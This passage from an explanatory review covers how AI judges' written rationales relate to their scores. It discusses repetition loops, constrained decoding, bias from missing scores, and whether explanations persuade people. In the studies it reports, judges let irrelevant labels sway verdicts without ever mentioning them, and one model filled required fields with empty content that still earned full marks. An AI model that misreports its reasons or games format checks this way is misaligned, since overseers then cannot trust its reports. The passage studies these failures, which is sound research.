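Pipis and colleagues explain part of the difference between student and teacher with a simple calculation, which also works for a judge. Suppose that at some point in a rationale, the teacher makes a new criticism 70% of the time and restates an earlier one 30% of the time. The student has learned that a new criticism is likely, but it can't tell which of five criticisms fits the response. The best it can do in training is to divide the 70% equally:

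| Next step | Probability in the student |
|---|---|
| Each of the five new criticisms | 0.14 |
| Restating the earlier criticism | 0.30 |

At a temperature of 0, the student model restates the earlier criticism because that is the single most likely next step. If the same choice comes up again, it repeats the criticism again. Each repetition also raises the probability the model assigns to repeating it in the next sentence.

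At a temperature of 1.0, the student would have about a 6 in a million chance of restating the criticism ten times in a row, if the probabilities stayed the same. But it has only a 0.14 probability of choosing the criticism that fits. Pipis and colleagues therefore call a higher temperature a stopgap. The higher temperature removed most loops, but the student models still wrote much longer responses than their teacher.

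*Circular Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes loops in which a model repeats numbers from loops in which it repeats statements. Number loops were about equally common in all types of model, but statement loops were much more common in reasoning models. Before a loop began, there was usually a change in the model's internal state and a burst of sentences in which it reflected on its own work. Software that monitors this state could perhaps stop a judge before it reaches its token limit.

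*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) provides the clearest measurement of unreadable verdicts from a judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared two models' answers to 80 prompts in both orders, ten times each, at a temperature of 0. It wrote an explanation before each verdict, and about 24% of the verdicts were unreadable. The failed outputs had reached the limit of 4,096 tokens, although such explanations normally take a few hundred. Claude Haiku 4.5 had almost no unreadable verdicts on the same task.

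Ayyagari attributes the failures to repetition and thinks an unusual setting caused it. The judge could use only 128 tokens for thinking, the minimum for this model, and a normal allowance would probably have prevented most of the failures. The failures were unevenly spread across comparisons. Most comparisons had at least nine readable verdicts out of ten, so the others must have lost nearly four or more on average. One comparison failed all ten times, which suggests that running a judge again doesn't always help.

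### A training method that damaged the rationales

Training can also cause these failures. When Chiang and colleagues trained a judge with TRACT's two losses one after the other instead of together, it sometimes wrote very long rationales and often left out the phrase "So the overall score is". Without that phrase, the program could not locate the score probabilities.

A likely reason is that the second phase trained the judge only on the squared error of the score. In training, the data supplies both the rationale and the phrase. The same parameters produce the text and the score, so changes that improve the score can damage the text without raising the loss.

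Some of the damaged outputs contain two different scores. In one example, the judge writes "(Score 5)" in the middle of its rationale and ends with an overall score of 4. In another, it writes "[5]" and then gives an overall score of 2. A program that takes the first number it finds would read a 5 in both cases without reporting an error.

### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding enforces a format while the model writes. At each step, the software rules out every token that would break the format and rescales the probabilities of the others:

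p_constrained(token) = p(token) ÷ Z

Here Z is the total probability of the allowed tokens. Suppose that, after [RESULT], a judge gives a probability of 0.40 to the digit 3, 0.40 to the other four digits together, and 0.20 to everything else, such as the word "three". If the software allows only the digits 1 to 5, then Z is 0.80. Dividing by Z raises the probability of a 3 to 0.50 and keeps the digits in the same proportion to each other.

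Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, proved that constraining the answer's format can't make the correct answer less likely if the format allows that answer and the reasoning before it stays the same. The constraint divides the probability of each allowed answer by the total probability of all allowed answers. That total is never greater than 1, so the division never lowers an allowed answer's probability. The proof doesn't cover constraints on the reasoning.

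Nguyen and colleagues found that constrained decoding did at least as well as unconstrained decoding when the prompt and output format were the same. They used open models on maths problems and letter puzzles to test earlier findings that constrained decoding made models reason worse. Models often performed worse when they had to reason inside JSON, a structured data format, but the researchers attribute this mainly to the different prompt and output format.

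Limiting the answer to a set of allowed values, such as one of four letters, helped more consistently than enforcing the format alone, with gains of up to 17.4%. For a judge, this would mean allowing only the digits 1 to 5 in the score field. Letting the model reason freely and constraining only the final answer had the lowest overhead, adding fewer than 15 tokens. Having a second model extract the answer nearly doubled the number of tokens.

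In the free-text trial in Ayyagari's study, about 24% of Gemini's verdicts were unreadable. That share fell to almost zero when Gemini had to return an explanation field followed by a verdict field that allowed only A, B or tie. In the main study, at least 99.8% of verdicts were valid for each of four judges on each of three benchmarks.

The constraint can't fully explain this improvement, because it would still let a looping judge repeat a sentence in the explanation field until it reached the token limit, before it gave a verdict. Ayyagari suspects that the structured format also made loops less likely. The study didn't test whether the verdicts became more accurate.

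A valid format also doesn't guarantee useful content. In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, Chavan (2026) gave 14 tasks with structured answers to five models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Four of the models produced a valid format in only 79% to 93% of cases without constrained decoding, while all five reached 100% with it. But in one task, a model that had to send an email wrote "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." as the body and still got full marks because every required field was present. Chavan calls this a "hollow rescue". A judge required to give an explanation and a score could likewise fill in both fields with useless content.

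### Rewarding the right format

Developers who train a judge with reinforcement learning can include the format in the reward. *MR. Judge* (2025), a judge for models that handle images as well as text, uses this formula:

reward = 0.9 × accuracy + 0.1 × format

The accuracy reward is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise, and the format reward is 1 if all the required labels are in place. An output with the right format but the wrong verdict earns 0.1, so good formatting can't make up for a wrong verdict. The format reward doesn't depend on what the rationale says.

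*Vero* (2026), a model for reasoning about images, has a slightly stricter reward, which requires at least one word of reasoning and penalizes long responses. The penalty rises linearly from 0 to 1 over the last 2,048 tokens before the length limit. This can discourage endless rationales, which a constraint on the score can't do. But unlike a constraint, a reward only makes a valid output more likely.

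### Getting a score from a failed output

The simplest remedy for a failed output is to run the judge again, but this can change the average score. In the earlier example, the critical rationales for Sam's email (60%) led to a mean score of 2.90 and the favourable ones (40%) to 3.80. Suppose that half of the critical rationales run past the token limit and the developer repeats the run until a score appears. The share of critical rationales falls to

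0.30 / (0.30 + 0.40) ≈ 43%

and the email's mean score rises from 3.26 to 3.41.

Alternatively, the software can add the delimiter. When the rationale ends or reaches its limit, the program appends [RESULT] or "So the overall score is" and computes the mean score, as in TRACT. This always gives a score and takes only one more step of computation. But if the judge was stuck in a loop, the score depends on a rationale that never reached a conclusion, and it looks like any other score. A sensible precaution is to save the total probability of the five digits before rescaling and to flag outputs where that total is low or the rationale reached its limit.

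The remedies address different failures:

| Remedy | Repetition or endless text | Readable score |
|---|---|---|
| Training with a delimiter | Little help once the judge is stuck | More likely |
| Higher temperature | Fewer loops | More likely |
| Constraining only the score | No direct effect | Certain if the judge reaches the score |
| Format reward with a length penalty | Less likely | More likely |
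| Running the judge again | Helps if the failure was chance | More likely |
| Appending the delimiter | Still in the rationale | Certain |

None of these methods ensures that the rationale is useful. A reasonable combination is to let the judge write a free-form rationale up to a length limit, have the software add a delimiter, and then restrict the judge to the valid scores.

### Missing scores can bias the results

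Developers often leave out responses without a readable score, which is harmless only if the failures have nothing to do with quality. Suppose that a judge grades 100 responses, of which 80 are good and average 4, and 20 are bad and average 2. The mean is

(80 × 4 + 20 × 2) / 100 = 3.6

If half of the bad responses yield no score, and the ones that remain still average 2, the mean becomes

(80 × 4 + 10 × 2) / 90 ≈ 3.78

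The model seems better because the judge failed on its bad responses. Counting the ten missing scores as 1 would give a mean of 3.5, and counting them as 5 would give 3.9. The true mean must lie between these, so reporting both shows how much the missing scores could matter.

A case from medicine shows that the effect can be larger than this. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DrugClaw and DrugAudit*, compared seven systems that answer questions about drugs. Two of these were versions of their own system, DrugClaw. The judges' verdicts were unreadable for 30% to 35% of the linear version's answers and 47% to 50% of the graph version's. The table shows the overall index with Llama-3.1-70B as the judge:

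| System | Unreadable verdicts left out | Unreadable verdicts counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| DrugClaw, graph version | 0.632 | 0.504 |
| DrugClaw, linear version | 0.626 | 0.548 |
| GPT-5 without tools | 0.513 | 0.513 |

The graph version falls from first place to third, just behind GPT-5. Counting every unreadable verdict as wrong probably penalizes some correct answers, but leaving out half of the answers is also hard to defend. The prompt asked these judges for the verdict before the reason, so a score-first format doesn't prevent all failures. Wang and colleagues suggest that the graph version's answers were harder to judge because they made many claims at once.

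Other studies found patterns in the failures too. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), which tests judges on how well AI agents use software tools, about 3.3% of judge calls still had no verdict after two rounds of retries. These failures were linked to the longest outputs, which nearly reached some judges' input limits. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), 9.7% of about 193,000 outputs got no label because the judge failed, and smaller models tended to fail more often. If each judge's accuracy covers only the outputs it labeled, the judges are scored on different sets of outputs.

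*JudgeSense* (2026) measures whether a judge gives the same verdict when the prompt is reworded. It counts an unreadable output as a disagreement but reports refusals separately, because a judge that refuses hasn't made a judgment. If refusals counted as verdicts, a judge that refused every request would get a perfect consistency score. The benchmark also compares judges on the items that all of them answered.

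A program can misread a judge's score, and checking for missing scores doesn't catch this. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), a judge gave answers to trivia questions labels that included CORRECT and INCORRECT. The program searched for "CORRECT" first and also found it inside "INCORRECT", so it recorded 190 correct answers and no incorrect ones. The researchers noticed because a model with 1.5 billion parameters could not have got everything right, and they had already read some of its wrong answers.

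## What can people learn from the rationales?

A rationale could be useful to people even if it makes the score no more accurate. Kim and colleagues wrote that Prometheus's feedback makes its grading interpretable, and they suggested that developers read it to learn how their own models behave. With Sam's email, a person might use rationales in four ways:

| Use | Example |
|---|---|
| Spotting a misread rubric | The rationale praises the clear request, but the rubric asks only about formality. |
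| Checking a cited flaw | The rationale quotes "Thanks a bunch", and the reader looks for the phrase in the email. |
| Finding a bias | The rationales for a hundred emails keep praising the longer ones. |
| Guiding a revision | Sam replaces the two casual phrases. |

Researchers have run controlled experiments on using rationales to check flaws and guide revisions. The evidence on using them to spot misread rubrics and biases comes mostly from individual cases and small user studies.

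### Which rationales people prefer

In 2023, Kim and colleagues asked nine crowd workers to compare feedback from three judge models: Prometheus, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo. They divided the workers into three groups, one for each pair of models. The workers scored each response themselves, chose the better of two pieces of feedback on it, and gave a reason for rejecting the other. They preferred Prometheus's feedback to GPT-4's 58.62% of the time and to GPT-3.5-Turbo's 79.57% of the time.

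The workers rejected GPT-4's feedback mostly because it was too general, and Prometheus's mostly because it was too critical. Kim and colleagues suspect that Prometheus is so critical because they trained it only to evaluate. The training data may also have contributed, since the feedback in four out of five examples explains a score below 5 and so has to include some criticism.

These preferences don't show that the feedback was correct. A specific criticism can be more appealing than a vague one even if it is mistaken. The workers chose their reasons from six options, none of which was that the feedback was factually wrong.

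### Correct criticism with the wrong score

A rationale can show that a judge has misapplied a rubric. In *RealMath-Eval*, judges graded 224 solutions by high-school students, analysing the steps before they gave a score. The researchers describe four solutions for which Gemini 3 Pro's score was much higher than the expert's:

| Problem | Content of the rationale | Judge's score | Expert's score |
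|---|---|---|---|
| Trigonometry | There is a "Major Error" early on, but the later steps deserve credit. | 11 out of 14 | 2 out of 14 |
| Sequence, first student | The proof checks only a few terms, and the sum is wrong. | 10 out of 14 | 5 out of 14 |
| Triangle | The missing algebra is implied by the mention of the law of cosines. | 14 out of 14 | 9 out of 14 |
| Sequence, second student | The student used a valid alternative method. | 7 out of 14 | 1 out of 14 |

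In the trigonometry problem, the student replaced 2 sin x cos x with 2 sin 2x instead of sin 2x. The judge noticed this but still gave credit for later work on the wrong function. Under the expert's marking scheme, the mistake invalidated most of the work that followed. A teacher who knows the scheme could see from the rationale why the score is too high. The rationale for the first student's sequence problem also shows why the score is too high, since the judge found both faults but deducted too little for them.

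The rationale for the second student's work would be less helpful because it describes an incomplete derivation as complete. A teacher would have to read that work to find the mistake, which removes much of the benefit of automatic grading.

The researchers selected these cases from the 64 in which Gemini's score differed from the expert's by at least two points. They already knew the expert's score, so the cases don't show how often a teacher without it would notice the problem. People don't normally differ this much; when a second person graded 50 of the solutions, no score differed by two points or more.

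Correcting a judge that misapplies a rubric can also be hard. Adding a verification step to the prompt increased Gemini's share of these large errors from 28.7% to 34.8%. Giving the judge two graded solutions to the same problem left exact agreement with the expert below 40%. But neither change included an instruction to stop giving credit after a serious error, which is the obvious correction for the trigonometry problem.

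### Clear explanations of wrong verdicts

In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) studied whether rationales improve verdicts and what readers can infer from the rationales. Their benchmark has 2,205 pairs of responses in English, French, Spanish, Urdu, Hindi, Norwegian and Yoruba. For each pair, an annotator chose the better response or declared a tie on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and wrote a reason for each choice. The researchers compared these choices with the verdicts of twelve judges, from the small Phi-4-mini to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

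They measured agreement by macro-F1, as Lee and colleagues did. For each label, the F1 score combines precision and recall. For the label A, precision is the share of the judge's A verdicts that are correct, and recall is the share of the annotators' A choices that the judge finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1, reported here on a scale from 0 to 100, is the average of the F1 scores for A, B and tie. A judge therefore can't do well by always giving the most common label.

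Asking the judges for a rationale of one or two sentences before each verdict raised their average macro-F1 by 1.4 points, from about 38, when they assessed all five criteria together. It lowered macro-F1 by 1.5 points when they assessed each criterion separately, with the largest drop (4.6 points) on truthfulness. These effects are small compared with the 3.2 points that choosing the best of three prompt wordings for each judge and criterion would have added on average.

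The 1.4-point gain came from three small judges that often gave unreadable verdicts, which count as errors. With rationales, their share of readable verdicts rose by 10.9 percentage points and their macro-F1 by 7.0 points. The other nine judges must therefore have lost about half a point on average. The three small judges' results give some support to the claim that explaining first reduces unusable output, but the effect depends on the model. For Llama-3.1-70B, the share of readable verdicts fell from 97.9% to 83.5%.

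Members of the research team read 390 rationales in English, Norwegian and Urdu and tried to work out which verdict each one supported, without seeing the instruction or the responses. When the judge's verdict was wrong, they identified it from 87% of the rationales and inferred the correct verdict from 2%. Most of the others were too unclear to tell. When the judge's verdict was right, they identified it from 85% of the rationales, so the judges explained their wrong verdicts about as clearly as their right ones.

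The 2% is low partly because a rationale that argues for A can't also argue for B. People who use a judge can usually see the responses too, and the test didn't measure how many mistakes they would find by checking the rationale against the responses. Some of the verdicts counted as wrong may also be reasonable, since each label came from one annotator and a reviewer, and criteria such as naturalness are partly a matter of taste. But the result shows that a clear, coherent rationale is not a sign of a correct verdict.

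By an automatic measure, rationales for wrong verdicts covered somewhat less of the annotators' reasoning than those for correct ones. But someone who relies on a judge usually has no human explanation to compare the rationale with. Asking another judge is not a dependable check either, because when one of the five best judges was wrong, another of the five was wrong on the same comparison 69% of the time.

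### Finding a bias takes many judgments

A single rationale that praises an email for its length can't establish that the judge is biased, because longer emails are sometimes better. Mikhailov and colleagues found biases by counting verdicts. The judges compared each pair of responses in both orders. For 15.0% of the pairs they chose whichever response came first both times, and for 4.2% they chose whichever came second. They also preferred the longer response in 64.9% of comparisons, while people did so in 60.2%. The researchers didn't ask for rationales, so they didn't test whether a reader could have found these biases in rationales. A judge might also favour long responses without mentioning length in its rationale.

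Software can help people look for patterns across many explanations. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (2025) describes a method that summarises a judge's decisions about harmful content as a short list of rules. The rules matched the judge's behaviour well, and participants in a user study found them significantly more useful than a simpler kind of summary. However, the participants had trouble making sense of the rules, and their understanding of the judge improved only marginally.

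*ExCritique* (2026) presents a visual tool for examining many AI-generated explanations and automatic measures of their quality. In a short, timed experiment, people found more examples with problems using this tool than using a simpler one. This suggests that the tool can help people find faults in explanations more efficiently, but they would still miss a bias that leaves no trace in the text.

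### Critiques help people find more errors

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI, 2022) tested whether written critiques help people find flaws in summaries. People who saw eight critiques from a language model listed about 50% more flaws than people who saw none. Some summaries contained a flaw that another person had deliberately hidden. People found the hidden flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with the critiques.

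The people who wrote the misleading summaries then checked whether each reported flaw was real. The share of real flaws was 73% without the critiques and 71% with them. Because people reported more flaws with the critiques, the number of real ones per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96, and the number of false ones from about 0.23 to 0.39. The critiques also made people stricter, lowering their average rating of summaries written by the model from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

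The experiment also suggests a limit to what people can learn from critiques. Saunders and colleagues compared how well their models could detect a flawed summary with how well the models could point out the flaw, and concluded that even large models may detect problems that their critiques leave out.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a model, CriticGPT, to criticise code. It found more bugs than the people OpenAI paid to review code, but it also invented some. Reviewers who worked with CriticGPT found about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer invented ones. According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), reviewers with CriticGPT's help outperformed those without it 60% of the time.

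These critics are old, but the experiments are still informative because they compare people with and without help. The critics listed possible flaws, whereas an ordinary judge's rationale comes with a score or a verdict.

### Explanations can persuade people of wrong verdicts

In a newer set of experiments, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, studied people who checked whether sentences from Google's Gemini were accurate. An AI assistant searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a judgment. Different groups saw different parts of this output, which separated the evidence from the judgment. The main analysis covers 280 sentences on which the assistant was unsure, and its judgments were right for 60.5% of them.

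The table shows how often people were right, depending on whether the assistant was:

| What people saw | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and judgments | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |

The full explanation helped most when it was right and did the most harm when it was wrong, so it didn't significantly improve accuracy overall. The quotations alone helped when the assistant's judgment was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Seeing only the overall judgment didn't significantly mislead people, but seeing it with the reasoning did. People may therefore be more likely to accept a wrong verdict when it comes with a rationale.

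Jain and colleagues also showed people two opposing explanations, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not. This prevented the harm but also removed the benefit. In a later round, the people's accuracy when checking facts on their own had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% on the whole set of 1,918 sentences. The quotations no longer helped them on the difficult sentences, and showing them the reasoning, judgments and confidence made them less accurate.

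Explanations helped more in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which used questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. People were right 72.5% of the time when they saw a model's answer with its explanation, 55.5% with explanations written by experts, and 48.5% with only the answer. People who saw only the answer rejected wrong answers 27.5% of the time. Those who also saw the model's explanation did so more often, but still less than half the time.

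The two studies' results may differ because the LSAT explanations were easier to check. An LSAT question usually contains everything needed to answer it, so a careful reader can find a gap in an explanation. To check a fact, people need outside information, and the assistant had chosen much of what they saw. The fact-checking study also focused on sentences that were difficult for the assistant. If ease of checking explains the difference, a rationale about the tone of Sam's email should be fairly safe to use, because the reader can check it against the short email. A rationale about a medical answer could be more misleading.

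The same risk applies when several people read one AI-written assessment. In a small study in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a machine learning conference submission based on the same AI critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the four original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The shared critique may have made the readers' views more alike, much as a written rationale narrows the spread of a judge's scores, but four ratings are too few to tell. Survey respondents in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), a report on AI reviews at the AAAI conference, valued the AI reviews for catching technical errors that human reviewers had missed, but also reported misreadings and warned that the reviews could mislead decision-makers.

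A judge could present its output much as the fact-checking study presented quotations. It would first show the reader "No worries" and "Thanks a bunch", and reveal its argument and score only once the reader had formed an opinion. These experiments didn't test this with a judge's rationales.

### Using criticism to improve a response

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined whether a judge's explanations support its verdicts and whether its judgments help improve other models. The judges checked answers to medical and scientific questions against a list of criteria. A larger model, gpt-oss-120B, then decided whether each explanation supported the accompanying verdict.

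In seven of eight settings, explanations written after the verdict supported it more often than explanations written before it. A judge that writes its explanation to fit a verdict it has already given would be expected to produce the same result, so this doesn't show that the later explanations are more informative. Giving the verdict first produced the most accurate verdicts in five of the eight settings.

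The researchers also used the judges to train other models, rewarding answers that met more of the criteria. Judges that gave the verdict before the explanation produced the best average result in 12 of 16 comparisons, although many differences were small. Judges with better explanations did not always train better models. Replacing true-or-false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10 improved the trained model in 10 of 16 comparisons, even though the explanations then supported the verdicts less often in seven of eight settings. Ratings separate answers that would otherwise tie, which gives the model more to learn from.

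A different experiment tested criticism as a guide to revision:

1. A model answered a question.
2. The judge compared the answer with the criteria and chose one to three types of improvement from a fixed list of eight.
3. The judge wrote specific advice based on these types, without access to the criteria.
4. The first model revised its answer once, and gpt-oss-120B graded the result.

The revised answers scored higher than the originals in all eight settings, by 1.1 to 22.8 points. Advice from Qwen3-30B-A3B helped more than advice from gpt-oss-20B every time, so the choice of judge matters. But Zhang and colleagues compared the revisions only with the original answers, and a model might also improve its answer if asked to try again without advice.

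Saunders and colleagues did make that comparison in 2022. Their large models wrote better revisions with a critique than without one, but only when the researchers generated several critiques and used the one the model rated most helpful. Generating several revisions without critiques and choosing the best seemed to work at least as well for a similar amount of computation. Small models hardly improved with either method. A model did the rewriting in both studies, so the results don't show how much the same advice would help a person like Sam.

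## Does the rationale reveal what produced the score?

The rationale for Sam's email cites two casual phrases, and the score is 3. A reader will probably assume that the phrases caused the 3, but this assumption combines three properties:

| Property | Meaning for Sam's email |
|---|---|
| Agreement | Someone who reads only the rationale would expect a score of about 3. |
| Effect | A different rationale would have made a different score more likely. |
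| Completeness | The rationale mentions everything that affected the score. |

Whether a rationale affects the score, agrees with it, and correctly lists its causes are separate questions. If the judge writes the score first, the rationale has no effect on it, but it can agree with the score and could even list every cause correctly. *Judging the Justification* (2026) makes a similar distinction. A rationale can contain only well-supported claims but leave out something important, or cover the relevant points but reach a verdict that contradicts them.

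A rationale written before the score can affect it, but the two won't necessarily agree. In the earlier example, the judge still has a 10% chance of giving the email a 4 after writing the rationale about casual phrases, although the rubric reserves a 4 for emails with a single slip.

It doesn't guarantee completeness either. Suppose that the prompt also mentions that Sam is a senior manager, which has nothing to do with the rubric. This lowers the chance of the critical rationale from 60% to 20%, while the mean score after each rationale stays at 2.90 or 3.80. The overall mean rises from 3.26 to

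0.2 × 2.90 + 0.8 × 3.80 = 3.62

In every run, the score depends on the rationale, and each rationale discusses only the wording of the email. Yet Sam's job title raised the average score by 0.36, and someone reading the rationales would not learn this.

Most evidence about rationales concerns whether they agree with the verdict or how convincing they are. In *PRIMEAPE*, for example, readers could work out most verdicts from the rationales, which is a test of agreement. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) argues that research on judges has concentrated on reliability (whether results are consistent) and neglected validity (whether a judge measures what it is supposed to measure). It lists explainability among the abilities that need closer scrutiny. In its terms, a rationale that looks plausible has only face validity.

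### Changing a label and keeping the text

To test whether a rationale is complete, researchers add an irrelevant detail to the prompt and leave the responses unchanged. If the verdict changes and the rationale doesn't mention the detail, the rationale is incomplete.

*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash as judges on 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. In one test, the researchers labeled one response as from 1950 and the other as from 2025, then swapped the labels. GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it was labeled 2025 and 42% of the time when it was labeled 1950. Neither judge's rationales mentioned any of the labels.

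A larger study by Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, covered six judges and six kinds of label. These are some of the results. The shift is the change in how often the judge chose the first response after a swap of the labels, in percentage points:

| Judge | Label | Texts | Shift | Reasons that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | Date | Stories | 71 | 0% |
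| Qwen3-235B | Author's education | Stories | 74 | 13% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Date | Answers | 37 | 46% |
| Qwen3-235B | Date | Answers | 32 | 57% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Author's ethnicity | Answers | 0 | 25% |
| Qwen3-235B | Author's ethnicity | Answers | 3 | 46% |

The first two rows show large effects that the judges rarely or never mentioned in their reasons. In the last two, the judges often mentioned ethnicity although it had almost no overall effect on their choices, so a mention does not prove that a judge used the label.

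The shift column gives a net figure, so it would show no effect if the label changed as many verdicts in one direction as in the other. The share of mentions covers all verdicts, including those the label didn't change, so even a judge with perfect explanations would not reach 100%. Counting mentions only where the verdict changed would be a better measure, though it would make no difference for judges that never mentioned the label.

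In both studies, the judges had to give the verdict before the reason, so the results don't show whether judges that give the reason first would mention the labels more often.

### Five versions of the same comparison

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, also measured changes in the explanations. Five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each compared 1,000 pairs of summaries. In the main experiments, both summaries came from the same language model and were about equally good. Two people checked 100 pairs and called 94 and 92 of them ties. The labels nevertheless attributed one summary to a language model and the other to traditional software. There were five conditions:

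| Condition | What the judge sees |
|---|---|
| Blind | No labels |
| Truth | The standard labels, which are correct when the summaries really come from different sources |
| Flip | The same labels, swapped |
| Placebo | A credible-looking badge that carries no information |
| Reveal-After | The swapped labels first, then the standard ones |

The researchers measured how often the judges declared a tie, how much the labels shifted their verdicts, and how often the judges changed their verdicts after the reveal. For pairs whose verdict stayed the same, they also measured how much the explanation changed and whether its wording leaned towards the label.

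They tried three prompts. One asked for a verdict and a brief explanation. Another added four criteria: accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. The paper describes this as reasoning before deciding, but the printed prompt still puts the verdict before the explanation. The third prompt was the proposed remedy, Proof-Before-Preference, which has three steps:

1. The judge writes notes on each criterion, quoting the passages that support them. It gives no scores or verdict yet.
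2. The notes are now fixed. Using only these notes, the judge gives each summary 0 to 5 points per criterion.
3. The points determine the verdict, and the judge adds a one-sentence justification that refers to the notes.

The table shows the averages for the five judges:

| Prompt | Chose the "language model" summary: Blind | Truth | Declared a tie: Blind | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and explanation | 50.6% | 92.2% | 0% | 0% |
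| Four criteria | 14.5% | 78.6% | 76.3% | 14.4% |
| Proof-Before-Preference | 5.4% | 5.8% | 89.3% | 88.7% |

With the first two prompts, the labels changed a large share of the verdicts, even though the summaries were the same. The meaningless badge had a smaller effect on average. It raised the 50.6% figure to 75.8% and the 14.5% figure to 57.7%. With Proof-Before-Preference, neither the labels nor the badge made much difference. In the Reveal-After condition, the judges changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts with the first two prompts and 5% to 22% with Proof-Before-Preference.

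The results on the explanations are less clear. By the researchers' measure, explanations leaned towards the label in about 43% of cases for Mistral-7B and 25% to 35% for Llama-3.1-8B, but in at most 10% for the other three judges. The researchers also report that explanations changed a great deal even when the verdict did not, by 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. Their formula is

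change = (1 − cosine similarity) / 2

A change of 0.78 would require a cosine similarity of −0.56, so the vectors representing the two explanations would have to point in largely opposite directions. That is hard to believe for two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries, so the figure may be wrong.

The Flip results are also unclear, because the paper reports both that judges with the simplest prompt followed the misleading labels and that they moved slightly away from them.

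Most of the remedy's successes are ties. Ties were usually right for these pairs, but a judge that always declared a tie would also ignore every label. Tapwal and colleagues report that their judges almost always preferred a language model's summary to one by traditional software, but they don't say which prompt this applies to, so it is unclear whether judges can still identify a clearly better summary under Proof-Before-Preference. The judge also sees the labels and summaries again when it assigns the points, so its notes may not be the only influence on the verdict.

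### A definition that a working rationale would fail

Tapwal and colleagues start from a formal definition of a faithful explanation:

Pr(r | X, e) = Pr(r | X)

Here r is the judge's decision, X stands for the relevant features of the texts, and e is the explanation. The equation requires that, for given texts, the explanation doesn't change the distribution of decisions. This is meant to exclude explanations influenced by anything outside the texts, such as a label.

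But a rationale that influences the score violates this definition. For Sam's email without the job title, the probability of a 3 is 0.54 overall and 0.70 after the rationale about casual phrases. The two sides of the equation differ because the rationale influences the score, as it is supposed to in a rationale-first judge.

If the score varies between runs, explanations written after the score also fail a test of whether reading the explanation changes the probabilities of the possible scores. Someone who reads that the email is too casual can infer that a low score is more likely, even though the explanation had no effect on the score. A judge that wrote "This email has strengths and weaknesses" every time would pass, because its explanation gives no information about the score.

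The definition is also too easy to satisfy at a temperature of 0, which these experiments use. If the judge always reaches the same decision about the same prompt, that decision has a probability of 1 with or without the explanation. Without labels, any explanation would count as faithful.

The experiments don't test this equation directly. They test a different condition, cue invariance, in which C stands for the labels:

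Pr(r | X, C) = Pr(r | X)

A second condition also requires the measured features of the explanation to stay the same. These conditions are reasonable for a fair judge, but they concern bias more than faithfulness. A judge that writes "I preferred this answer because an expert wrote it" may be biased and still explain its verdict correctly, while one that ignores all labels may still misreport which part of the text mattered. Tapwal and colleagues call cue invariance necessary but not sufficient for reliable explanations, but the example of the biased judge suggests that it isn't necessary for faithful ones.

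### Replacing or shortening the rationale

Researchers can measure a rationale's effect by giving the judge a different rationale for the same input and checking whether the score changes. They can also cut the rationale off after a sentence or two and then ask for the score. If the score is the same as with the full rationale, the omitted text probably had little effect.

Such a test has to leave out any sentence that states the score, because the judge may otherwise simply copy the number. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) found that the reasoning had already settled the verdict by the time the open model gpt-oss-120b stated it. The model wrote its reasoning first, and in each of 279 responses the verdict it then gave had a probability of at least 0.99998.

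For judges with special training, the best evidence that the rationale affects the score comes from the TRACT experiments. Chiang and colleagues found that a judge made much larger errors with its own rationales than with GPT-4's. Only the rationale differed, so it must have affected the scores. The size of the effect may be unusual, because the judge had trained on GPT-4's rationales.

The comparison doesn't show what led the judge to write its own rationale. If a detail such as Sam's job title made the judge write a more favourable rationale, the score would still follow that rationale, and the replacement test would give the same result.

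Combining the two kinds of test could separate these influences. The judge would first write rationales with and without the job title in the prompt. It would then score the email with each rationale, again with and without the title:

| What changes the score | Likely route of influence |
|---|---|
| Only the choice of rationale | The title affects the score through the rationale |
| Only the title in the scoring prompt | The title affects the score directly |
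| Both | The title affects the score in both ways |

This would work only if the title changed the rationales or the scores, and it would need many rationales of each kind.

### Judges that overrule their own reasoning

A judge may record the right evidence and still give a verdict that doesn't fit it. In *Cherry-pick Override*, judges checked claims against evidence and could answer that the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, was conflicting or was insufficient. On 150 claims with conflicting evidence, they often answered that it supported or refuted the claim. In a variant of the test, each judge first listed the evidence for and against the claim, then received its own list and gave a verdict.

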